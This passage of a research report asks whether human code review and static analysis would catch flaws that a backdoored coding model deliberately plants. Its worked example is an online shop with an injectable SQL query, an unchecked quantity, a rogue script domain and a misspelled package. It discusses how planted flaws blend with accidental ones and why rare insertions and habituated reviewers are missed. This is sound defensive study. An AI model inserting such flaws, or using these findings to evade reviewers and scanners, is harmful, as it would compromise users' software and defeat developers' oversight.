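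| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks, six models | Attacks on the running program | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% (and working) |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 applications online | AI auditors, then two experts | Not tested | 9% (no flaw found) |
| Veracode | 80 functions, 11 newest models | Veracode's scanner | Not tested | 50–68% |

Despite its commercial interest, Veracode reports a much higher share of secure code than Wu and colleagues do. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 83% for SQL injection, while only 23.7% of the working solutions in Wu and colleagues' SQL tasks resisted attack. The results differ because Veracode asks for a single query, for which the standard safe method is always a correct answer. Wu and colleagues used real projects in which programmers had already made mistakes, and they failed a solution if one attack succeeded.

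The order is reversed for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a page to run their own script. Veracode's average pass rate is 15%, while 34.7% of working solutions in Wu and colleagues' tasks pass. Preventing this flaw requires knowing which values come from users. Veracode gives its models only one function, which often doesn't show this, whereas an agent can read the rest of the project.

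Veracode's averages are also hard to reconcile. Its pass rates for the four weaknesses are 83%, 87%, 15% and 12%, which average 49%. The tasks were divided evenly among the weaknesses, so the overall pass rate should be close to 49%, but Veracode reports 56%. The figures may cover different sets of models.

Assistants do much better on some other sets of tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks, without being asked to make it secure. On BaxBench, the published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 56%, and *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports 61% from its own small rerun. There is therefore no single rate at which assistants write vulnerable code. The rate is low on some short, familiar tasks and very high on tasks where people have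 already written vulnerable code.

### Wrong package names and unexplained domains

None of the audits in the table counted scripts from unexplained domains or wrong package names. Pearce and colleagues and Veracode looked for a predetermined weakness in each task. Neither problem is among the 24 weakness types that Wu and colleagues covered, and an extra script tag would probably pass their tests, which rerun attacks on a different flaw. Deng and colleagues came closest, with 73 "supply chain failures", but that category also includes exposed passwords and outdated packages, and they did not count either problem separately.

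*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. These figures would not include a misspelled name that an attacker had already registered, because that package exists.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) found known malicious web addresses in an average of 4.24% of the code generated by four models released in 2024. Its prompts were designed to expose this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Models can therefore insert even a criminal's web address by accident, presumably from their training data.

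### A planted flaw among accidental ones

Applications like those in Deng and colleagues' sample already have about six vulnerabilities on average, so a planted one of an ordinary kind would not stand out. Repeating the request would not expose it either. Deng and colleagues ran every combination of task and settings three times, and in 22% of cases the vulnerability appeared in some runs but not others. In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the unsafe code anyway, so a warning comment beside a flaw isn't good evidence of sabotage.

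A planted flaw is harder to detect in tasks where models often introduce the same flaw by accident. Suppose a backdoored model adds SQL injection to a random tenth of its database tasks and otherwise performs like an ordinary model. On Wu and colleagues' tasks, the share of working solutions with the flaw would rise from about 76% to 79%. On Veracode's simpler tasks, it would rise from 17% to about 25%. The second increase is easier to see across thousands of samples, but a reviewer looking at one unsafe query could still explain it as an accident.

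These audits were not designed to measure deliberate insertion. A backdoored model would get the same score as the model it was made from if none of an audit's prompts contained its trigger. If some did, the judge would count the planted flaws along with the accidental ones.

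## How well human reviewers find a planted flaw

If an AI model deliberately writes an unsafe database query, a reviewer who asks for a safer one has stopped an attack, even if everyone thinks the flaw was a careless mistake. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about code review as a defense by planting ordinary flaws in a change and counting the reviewers who notice them.

### What a reviewer does with a diff

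A reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, then approves the change or sends it back. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Most said afterwards that they read from top to bottom and, when they reached a call to another function, went to read that function.

Reviewers spend much of their effort on matters other than security. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which most changes resulting from reviews improved the code's structure or documentation, and only 15% affected how the program worked. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite research on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.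 Most changes probably contain no vulnerability, so the low share doesn't prove that reviewers neglect security.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners about which issues they focused on in reviews, at first without mentioning security. Nine people named it. After the questionnaire mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it. Most respondents (126) worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, but 122 got no recognition for reviewing code with security in mind.

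Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found that reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. Comments record only what reviewers noticed, so researchers need to know where the flaws are to measure what reviewers miss.

### SQL injection and an unchecked quantity

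The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues tested flaws closely related to two in the online shop, the joined SQL query and the order for −3 lamps. Its 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed a Java change that managed employees' holidays. The invitation described the study as research on improving code review and did not mention security.

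The researchers randomly gave 80 people a version of the change that built a database query by joining strings. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number worked to the user's advantage. The two versions were 137 and 145 lines long, and each contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw and see how to exploit it. Both also had an ordinary bug in how they handled an unusual case, which the researchers used to check that people were making an effort. About half of the participants (76) found it.

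After the first review, the researchers revealed that the study was about security and asked about each reviewer's knowledge and habits. They then warned that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
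| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These counts come from the paper's tables. For the quantity flaw, the paper's text instead gives 18% for the first review, where the table's count gives 21%, and 40% for both reviews together, where the count gives 32%. The share of developers who found the SQL injection (65%) is about three times the share who found the quantity flaw (21%). The paper describes developers as seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but seven is an odds ratio, which compares the number of finders per non-finder in each group.

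Both flaws arise because the program trusts user input, and a programmer can fix both by handling that input properly, but the SQL injection is more familiar. People who found it mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had come across it before. People who found the quantity flaw more often credited a habit of checking every input. That flaw doesn't resemble a textbook attack, so they had to work out for themselves what a negative number would do.

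Reviewers who missed the SQL injection even after the warning mostly said they did not know enough about it, while those who missed the quantity flaw more often said they had not paid enough attention or had focused on something else. Eight of those who missed the quantity flaw had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability they were warned about. Across all participants, though, finding the ordinary bug had no measurable effect on whether someone found the vulnerability.

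Braz and colleagues also looked for reviewer characteristics that predicted success in the first review. People who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code did better, as did those who had reviewed code more often in the past year. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

These detection rates are probably higher than those of reviewers in general. The researchers excluded anyone who left no comment in the first review, so their sample omits reviewers who approve changes without comment. Of the 472 people who opened the experiment's web page, only 146 produced usable results, and they may be more conscientious than most. However, the low stakes may have reduced detection, since a mistake in the experiment could not harm anyone's product and the researchers acknowledge that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

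### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed their flaw found it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of a second look, because everyone who looked again had been warned. The warning was also an unusually strong hint, since reviewers at work almost never know for certain that a change contains a vulnerability.

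In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test with a weaker hint. They tested what they call the mental attitude hypothesis, that developers miss vulnerabilities largely because they don't treat security as part of the task at hand. Developers may regard security as someone else's responsibility, or assume that colleagues and tools have already handled it. If the hypothesis is right, many reviewers already know enough to find the flaw, and simply asking them to look for security problems should make them use that knowledge.

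The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords for storage with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group received no instructions about security. The second read a definition of a software vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a guide by the software security foundation OWASP, and some did not apply to this code. The other group's checklist had seven questions, all relevant.

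| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

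With the request, 84 of 117 reviewers (72%) found at least one of the flaws, compared with eight of 33 (24%) without it. The share of successful reviewers roughly tripled, which is a large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The paper's headline figure, an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, is again an odds ratio. The request did not claim that the code contained a flaw, so a team could truthfully attach it to every pull request. But each participant reviewed only one change, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last if reviewers saw the same request every day for months.

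The results support the mental attitude hypothesis as a partial explanation. Reviewers without security instructions often said they had been thinking about structure or readability, and three said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility. But more than half of the reviewers looking for security problems still missed the password in the log, mostly because they overlooked the line. Those who missed the MD5 flaw despite being asked to look for security problems usually said they did not know enough.

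Lack of knowledge also helps explain why the checklists made no significant difference. A checklist can point a reviewer to the line that names the algorithm, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is weak. One participant considered the choice of MD5 during the review and thought it was a good one. Other participants had spotted a flaw before they reached the relevant question, and a few ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said it helped.

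The experiment was too small to show that checklists are useless. For the password in the log, the paper's regression is compatible with anything from the longer checklist cutting the odds of detection by more than half to nearly quadrupling them. The experiment does show that most of the improvement came from the request alone.

### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers differ a good deal in how well they find vulnerabilities, even when they know to look for them. In a 2013 experiment cited by Braz and colleagues, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. The researchers concluded that manual review could be expensive and impractical, because several people may need to read the same code before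 one of them finds the flaw.

In that experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how readily they report a suspicion rather than how well they understand the code. A team that wants to catch planted flaws may have to accept more false alarms, and an author who receives many of them may start dismissing the reviewer's comments.

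Braz and her colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for either experiment, so we don't know how many harmless lines the reviewers objected to after the researchers asked them to look for security problems. If the number rose sharply, the request would take more of a busy team's time than the detection rates suggest.

### Flaws that Chromium OS reviewers missed

Experiments use small changes and volunteers. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) instead examines ordinary reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It uses a case-control design, a method from medicine, to look for differences between 516 reviews in which a reviewer pointed out a security defect and 374 that approved a change containing one.

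The researchers found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "overflow" and "attack" and reading the matches. They found the unsuccessful ones by tracing security bugs the project later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. Because they collected the two groups differently, and neither includes defects that nobody has discovered yet, 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate. The comparison can still show which kinds of defect are more common among the catches and which among the misses.

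| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

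Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to understand. Some C functions are notorious for writing past the end of the memory set aside for their output, and a reviewer who knows their names can object after reading one line. But to tell whether a program checks its input properly, a reviewer may have to trace a value through several files or run the code.

The SQL injection that 65% of reviewers found in the 2021 experiment was also a failure to handle input safely, but it was probably easier to spot than the 72 missed input checks. The experiment put all the relevant code on one page, and the dangerous line followed a well-known pattern. In a large project, a value can enter the program far from the place where it does harm, and the diff may show only one of those places.

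The researchers also used a statistical model to find what distinguished the two groups of reviews. The best predictor was the number of directories a change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the defect when there were more of them. The odds that a reviewer would catch the defect were about 4.5 times as high if the author had marked the change as a bug fix. Reviewers also did better if they had often reviewed the same file, or if they and the author regularly reviewed each other's work. A coding agent that adds a large feature across many directories therefore creates poor conditions for its reviewer, even apart from the amount of code to read.

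Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as possible reasons. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, so simply adding another person may not help. Longer reviews caught more defects, but finding a defect may be what made them longer. The researchers measured a review from its opening until someone merged or abandoned the change, and a reviewer who finds a defect will usually ask for another version.

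The study covers only one project, which has its own practices, and its method can reveal associations but not causes. The researchers also assert that code review can identify attempts to insert malicious code, but they did not measure how often it does.

### Code labelled as written by a model

All of these reviewers presumably thought another person had written the code, and they might be more suspicious if they knew a model had written it. Khojah and colleagues tested whether labeling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, for up to ten minutes each. People had written all of the original code before October 2021, but labels attributed certain passages to an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage was labeled for some participants but not for others.

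The eye tracker recorded how long a person's gaze rested on each passage and how far it jumped between rests. Long jumps suggest skimming rather than careful reading. Participants spent about five seconds longer on a six-line passage when it was labelled, up from the usual 15 seconds or so, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a labelled 25-line passage. The label made little difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps did not change, so participants apparently did not read labelled code more thoroughly, although many believed they had.

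The study does not show whether the extra seconds would expose more flaws, because the researchers added faults to the files but did not record who found them. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped those people find the bugs, or they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something odd.

In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same standards to all the code, regardless of its label. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected from a model. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. Both groups were thinking of accidental mistakes. A reviewer who checks logic less carefully because models usually get it right would be poorly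 prepared to catch a planted flaw.

Two other reactions could help against a backdoored model. One game developer said that strange code from a human colleague suggests there was some reason for it, whereas strange code from an AI stands out immediately. Labeling code as AI-written might therefore make reviewers less willing to give an unexplained line the benefit of the doubt. Seven participants also treated the prompt as a statement of requirements and checked the code against it, which gives a reviewer a reason to stop at a line that nobody asked for.

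### What this suggests about the online shop

No reviewer in these studies faced a change from someone trying to deceive them. Braz and her colleagues based their planted flaws on examples from a public catalogue of weaknesses and did not try to disguise them. Applying the results to the shop's four insertions therefore requires inference, which is much firmer for two of them than for the other two.

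The joined SQL query is almost the same flaw that 65% of reviewers found without a hint. An attentive reviewer of a small change would probably have a better than even chance of stopping it, and a higher chance if the team asked for a security review. Most developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment submitted such a query, so this would be a large improvement. The chance would be lower in a large change, or if the query were far from the form where the customer types.

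The closest figure for the order of −3 lamps is the 21% of reviewers who found the unchecked quantity. Of the other 52, only seven found it once they knew a vulnerability was present, compared with 13 of 28 for the SQL injection. A general request to think about security would therefore probably help less with this flaw. The flaw is a missing check, so no line in the diff shows it. A reviewer could find it by asking what would happen if a customer typed something absurd into each input, which is roughly the habit that successful reviewers described.

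None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice a script loaded from an unfamiliar domain. They might, because the whole script tag is visible on one line, like the dangerous functions that Chromium OS reviewers caught. But experienced programmers have learned to distrust those functions by name, and they would not recognize the attacker's domain. Web pages often load scripts from outside services, so reviewers may not question one more. It would be easier for them to question the tag if they could also see a prompt that asked only for a checkout page.

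Whether reviewers would notice a substituted package is also untested, and they have less information to work with. Most Python programmers have read the name `requests` many times and could easily mistake `requets` for it when skimming a list of packages. Reviewers said they follow calls to functions, but following a call into a package leads to code outside the diff. Eight of the practitioners whom Braz and Bacchelli surveyed said third-party libraries make security reviews difficult because the library's code is often not available to check.

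Asking a reviewer to look for security problems would help with these two insertions only if the reviewer thought of addresses and package names as security matters. A team could make a narrower request, asking the reviewer to account for every new outside address and package in the change. None of these researchers tried this, but it would mainly require the patience to look each one up.

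## How much generated code gets a careful review

The reviewers in the experiments with planted flaws had volunteered to read one short change. Their detection rates, such as the 65% who found the SQL injection, therefore apply only to code that someone reads with some care. At work, a reviewer may approve a change after a glance, or nobody except its author may look at it. Developers have described their review habits in surveys, and review tools record what they did.

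### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, and only 7% said they treat a pull request with a lot of AI-written code much like any other. However, 69% (140 of 202) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the agents' output, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

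Fewer developers bring in a second person. Half of the respondents require additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% said they rely on another developer when reviewing agent-written code. Both can be true because most changes are not high-risk, and about a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, who may have no colleague to ask. The extra review also happens only if somebody recognises the risk. A team would probably see the online shop's payment code as high-risk, but might not see one new line in a list of packages that way.

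Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or contacting an outside service, without looking closely. If an agent installs a malicious package, carefully reviewing the diff afterwards may be too late.

The respondents came mainly from social media and a paid survey platform, so they don't represent developers in general. They also judged their own carefulness.

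### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Several research groups have used AIDev, a dataset of public GitHub pull requests opened by coding agents. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 of these pull requests from 2,807 popular projects and classed 1,293 (3.85%) as security-related, meaning their main purpose was to prevent or fix a security problem.

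| | Security-related | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, as a share of those closed | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time from opening to closing | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours |
| Average number of review comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Most of the gap in merge rates between security and other pull requests comes from size, although Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine security changes more strictly. When the researchers compared pull requests with descriptions of similar length, the gap disappeared for short and medium ones and shrank to 6.8 points for the longest. The reported times include waiting as well as reading, so a median of nearly four hours doesn't mean that anyone read for that long.

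A short time is more informative because it limits how long anyone can have spent on a pull request after it opened. Half of the others closed within about seven minutes, though this median partly reflects the habits of one project that supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests. Even so, the right-hand column is the relevant one for a backdoored model, because an attacker would hide malicious code in something like a new checkout page rather than announce a security change.

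Other researchers looked for signs that a person had taken part. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, removed 1,249 (11%) of their initial 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev because they had no human comment. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no visible human participation in 84% of the same 33,596 pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues used. Of the total, 61% had no recorded review, and only AI agents had reviewed another 23%.

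Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 11% and 84%. Peralta and colleagues tried to remove pull requests that only bots had reviewed, but the set they kept still includes some that people closed without commenting. Their 11% therefore probably underestimates the share that had no human comment. They also inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand and found neither a round of feedback nor a reviewer's correction in 79% of them. Duma and colleagues, by contrast, count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone silently approved it.

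Someone may have read a change even if nobody commented on it. A maintainer can read it closely, find nothing wrong and merge it. The developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before the pull request opened, or colleagues may have discussed it in a meeting. People can also comment without reading carefully, and Duma and colleagues' category of human review includes remarks as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

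Human-written code also tends to get few comments. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts formal reviews by a human other than the author, including approvals without comments. It covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of those without detectable AI use had such a review, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

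That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. The rate was lowest, at under 30%, for what the paper calls fleet operators, which suggests people running many agents at once. Only about half of this group's pull requests had a human review in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the group was already getting less review than other people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI. In that sample, contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

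The trend over time may be more encouraging. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed merged agent-written pull requests and found that the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. When the threat is a backdoored model, the developer should not count, because they have already had one chance to reject the code by declining the suggestion.

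### A company that doubled its output

Unlike open-source projects, companies can require a review before every merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

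| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI use was not the only cause, and a more cautious estimate by He et al. is that it raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. If developers had spent the same hours on review as before, each change would have received 48% of the previous time. The median change also became 1.74 times as long, so the time per line would have fallen to a little over a quarter of what it was.

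Those figures depend on an assumption that the study doesn't test, because He and colleagues knew when people opened, reviewed and merged changes but not how long anyone spent reviewing them. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

Much of the adjustment to the higher volume came from skipping human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but because volume grew, the number reviewed rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, or 1.6 times per reviewer. If each reviewer's hours stayed the same, a change that a human reviewed got roughly 63% of the previous review time, while the other changes got no human review time.

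Developers may have worked slightly longer hours. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and more of the activity was outside normal hours. But this activity includes writing code, and every extra pull request adds to it. Individual reviewers' records suggest that reviews became less thorough. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled.

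The share of pull requests merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and developers did not undo a larger share of their changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence against sabotage. Developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and they have no reason to notice an extra script tag on a checkout page that still works.

By the end of the period, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its spending on it, so most firms have probably not gone as far.

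### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

Even a reviewer with enough time will almost never see a deliberately planted line. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for targets such as weapons in bag X-rays or tumours in scans. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. One explanation is that searchers learn that most images are clear and stop looking sooner. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, because their past suspicions have usually been wrong.

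It can be sensible for a reviewer to demand more evidence before objecting to a change. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a planted flaw, and a reviewer catches 65% of planted flaws and wrongly suspects 5% of harmless changes. Over 10,000 changes, the reviewer would raise about 500 false alarms and have a 65% chance of catching the one planted flaw. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, the reviewer is likely to stop objecting to lines that merely look odd, and will then miss more real attacks.

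The experiments with planted flaws can't show whether this happens with code, because every change in them contained a flaw. The nearest evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

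Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, since the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the study did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved during those months, reviewers would have had good reason to comment less and approve more. The study also did not vary how often flaws occurred or count the flaws that reviewers missed, so it did not test the prevalence effect.

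The effect may only partly carry over to code review, because following a program's logic is different from scanning an image. Some targets are also rarer than others. Unsafe database queries are common in generated code, so a reviewer who checks for them will keep finding some and has a reason to keep checking. A script from an attacker's domain or a package with a misspelled name is probably much rarer. If rarity does make code reviewers less attentive, it would increase the chance of missing these insertions the most.

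### Evidence of extra scrutiny

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trust an AI-written pull request less than a human-written one. Yet they reported making largely the same checks for both, and largely the same technical problems would lead them to stop a review.

Records of actual reviews show a modest difference in how people review AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. The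 study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

More comments do not always mean closer reading. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. Such instructions could account for some or all of a 9% difference in comments.

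At He and colleagues' company, an AI-written change got slightly more discussion than a comparable human-written one from the same month, but the share of all changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. That fall would help an attacker regardless of how AI-written changes compared with human-written ones.

Where the surveys and the records disagree, the records deserve more weight because self-reports can be wrong, as Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment showed. However, the records miss any careful reading that leaves no trace.

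The company's figures give a rough range for how often human review would stop the shop's joined SQL query. If an attentive reviewer has a 65% chance of catching the flaw, and only the 21% of changes with a written human comment get an attentive reading, review would stop it about 14% of the time. If all 68% of changes with any human review get an attentive reading, the figure rises to 44%. The lower figure is probably too low, because a reviewer who spotted the flaw in a change they would otherwise have approved silently would comment on it. The higher figure assumes that people who approve dozens of changes without comment read each one as attentively as volunteers in an experiment.

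## What static analysis can and cannot flag

By April 2026, about a third of the changes at the company that He et al. studied were getting no human review. A static analysis scanner can examine all of these changes and apply the same rules to each. Its main weakness is that it reports only the kinds of problem that someone has written a rule for.

Semgrep and CodeQL both support the main static analysis techniques: matching patterns in code, following untrusted data through a program, and checking the values of constants and settings.

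### Matching patterns in code

The simplest scanners look for the names of risky functions. Flawfinder, a free tool for C and C++, has a list of functions that have often led to vulnerabilities. It reports calls to these functions and uses the values passed to them to estimate the risk (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*).

Semgrep compares the structure of the code with a pattern. In the online shop, the line that looks up a customer might be:

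```
database.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Semgrep checks this line in three steps:

1. It parses the file, which means breaking the text down into calls, values and operations. This line becomes a call to `execute` with a single value, made by joining three pieces of text.
2. It compares each part of the program with the patterns in its rules. One pattern might describe any call to `execute` whose value is joined text.
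3. If a pattern fits, it reports the line along with the rule's explanation of the danger.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, note that Semgrep needs only the source files and doesn't have to build the program first. A team can therefore run it on just the files that a pull request changes.

A pattern like this also causes false alarms. If a developer splits a long query over two lines and joins the halves, the pattern matches even though no customer can influence the text. This happens because the pattern describes only the shape of the call, not where the text came from.

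### Following untrusted data

Taint analysis reduces these false alarms by tracing the data back to its origin. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) describes how CodeQL does this. CodeQL builds a database of the program's parts and how they connect, then runs its rules as queries on that database. A query for SQL injection defines sources, where untrusted data enters the program; sinks, operations that are dangerous if such data reaches them; and barriers, checks or conversions that make the data safe.

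Suppose the shop's lookup is spread over three lines:

```
name = form["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The analysis then goes as follows:

1. The form field is a source, so CodeQL marks the value in `name` as tainted.
2. The second line joins the tainted value to some fixed text. The result contains the customer's input, so `query` is tainted too.
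3. The third line passes `query` to `execute`, which is a sink. There was no barrier on the way, so CodeQL reports a vulnerability and shows the path from the form to the database.

CodeQL raises no alert for the safe version because the tainted value never becomes part of the query's text. It also raises no alert for the long query that a developer split over two lines, because neither half came from a taint source.

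A reviewer can easily follow a value through three lines of code. Taint analysis is more useful when the form that receives the value is far from the database call that uses it, a case the Chromium OS study suggests human reviewers handle badly. CodeQL can follow data between functions across a program, while the free version of Semgrep that Tang and colleagues tested follows it only within a single file.

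Taint analysis can miss data flows that pass through outside libraries, which most programs use. It normally relies on handwritten summaries of what each library function does with the data it receives, rather than examining the function's code. If a function has no summary, the analysis stops tracking the data there and raises no alert, even though the data would still reach the database when the program ran.

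### Checking constants and settings

Some flaws consist of a single unsafe value, such as the fixed encryption key and the weak encryption mode ECB that the backdoored tool suggested in Oh and colleagues' experiment. A rule against either one specifies a function, one of its inputs, and the unacceptable values for that input. The scanner finds each call to the function and checks the value. If the value is in a variable, the scanner tries to find the line that set it.

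A rule can also set a limit, such as the minimum number of times a program should hash a password before storing it. Each extra round makes the password slower to guess if the stored hash is stolen. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) uses a Semgrep rule that flags too few rounds, and cites a recommendation of at least 1,000 from the US standards body NIST.

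Rules that check settings can catch flaws that developers miss. Most of the developers who used the code generation tool in Oh and colleagues' study submitted code with both flaws. A scanner with two short rules would probably have flagged most of that code, since neither rule depends on what the program is for.

### The four insertions in the shop

The joined SQL query is the easiest of the shop's four insertions for a scanner to flag. A pattern rule flags it because of its shape, and taint analysis flags it because a customer's input reaches the database.

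Taint analysis would not flag the flaw that allows the order for −3 lamps. It can follow the quantity from the order form to the line that multiplies it by the price, but multiplication is not a dangerous operation. A rule against multiplying any number that a customer typed would flag much of the shop's ordinary arithmetic. The team could write a narrower rule that requires every order quantity to pass through a particular checking function, which would help if a later change removed the check. But whoever writes the rule must already have thought of negative quantities, and would presumably add the check at the same time.

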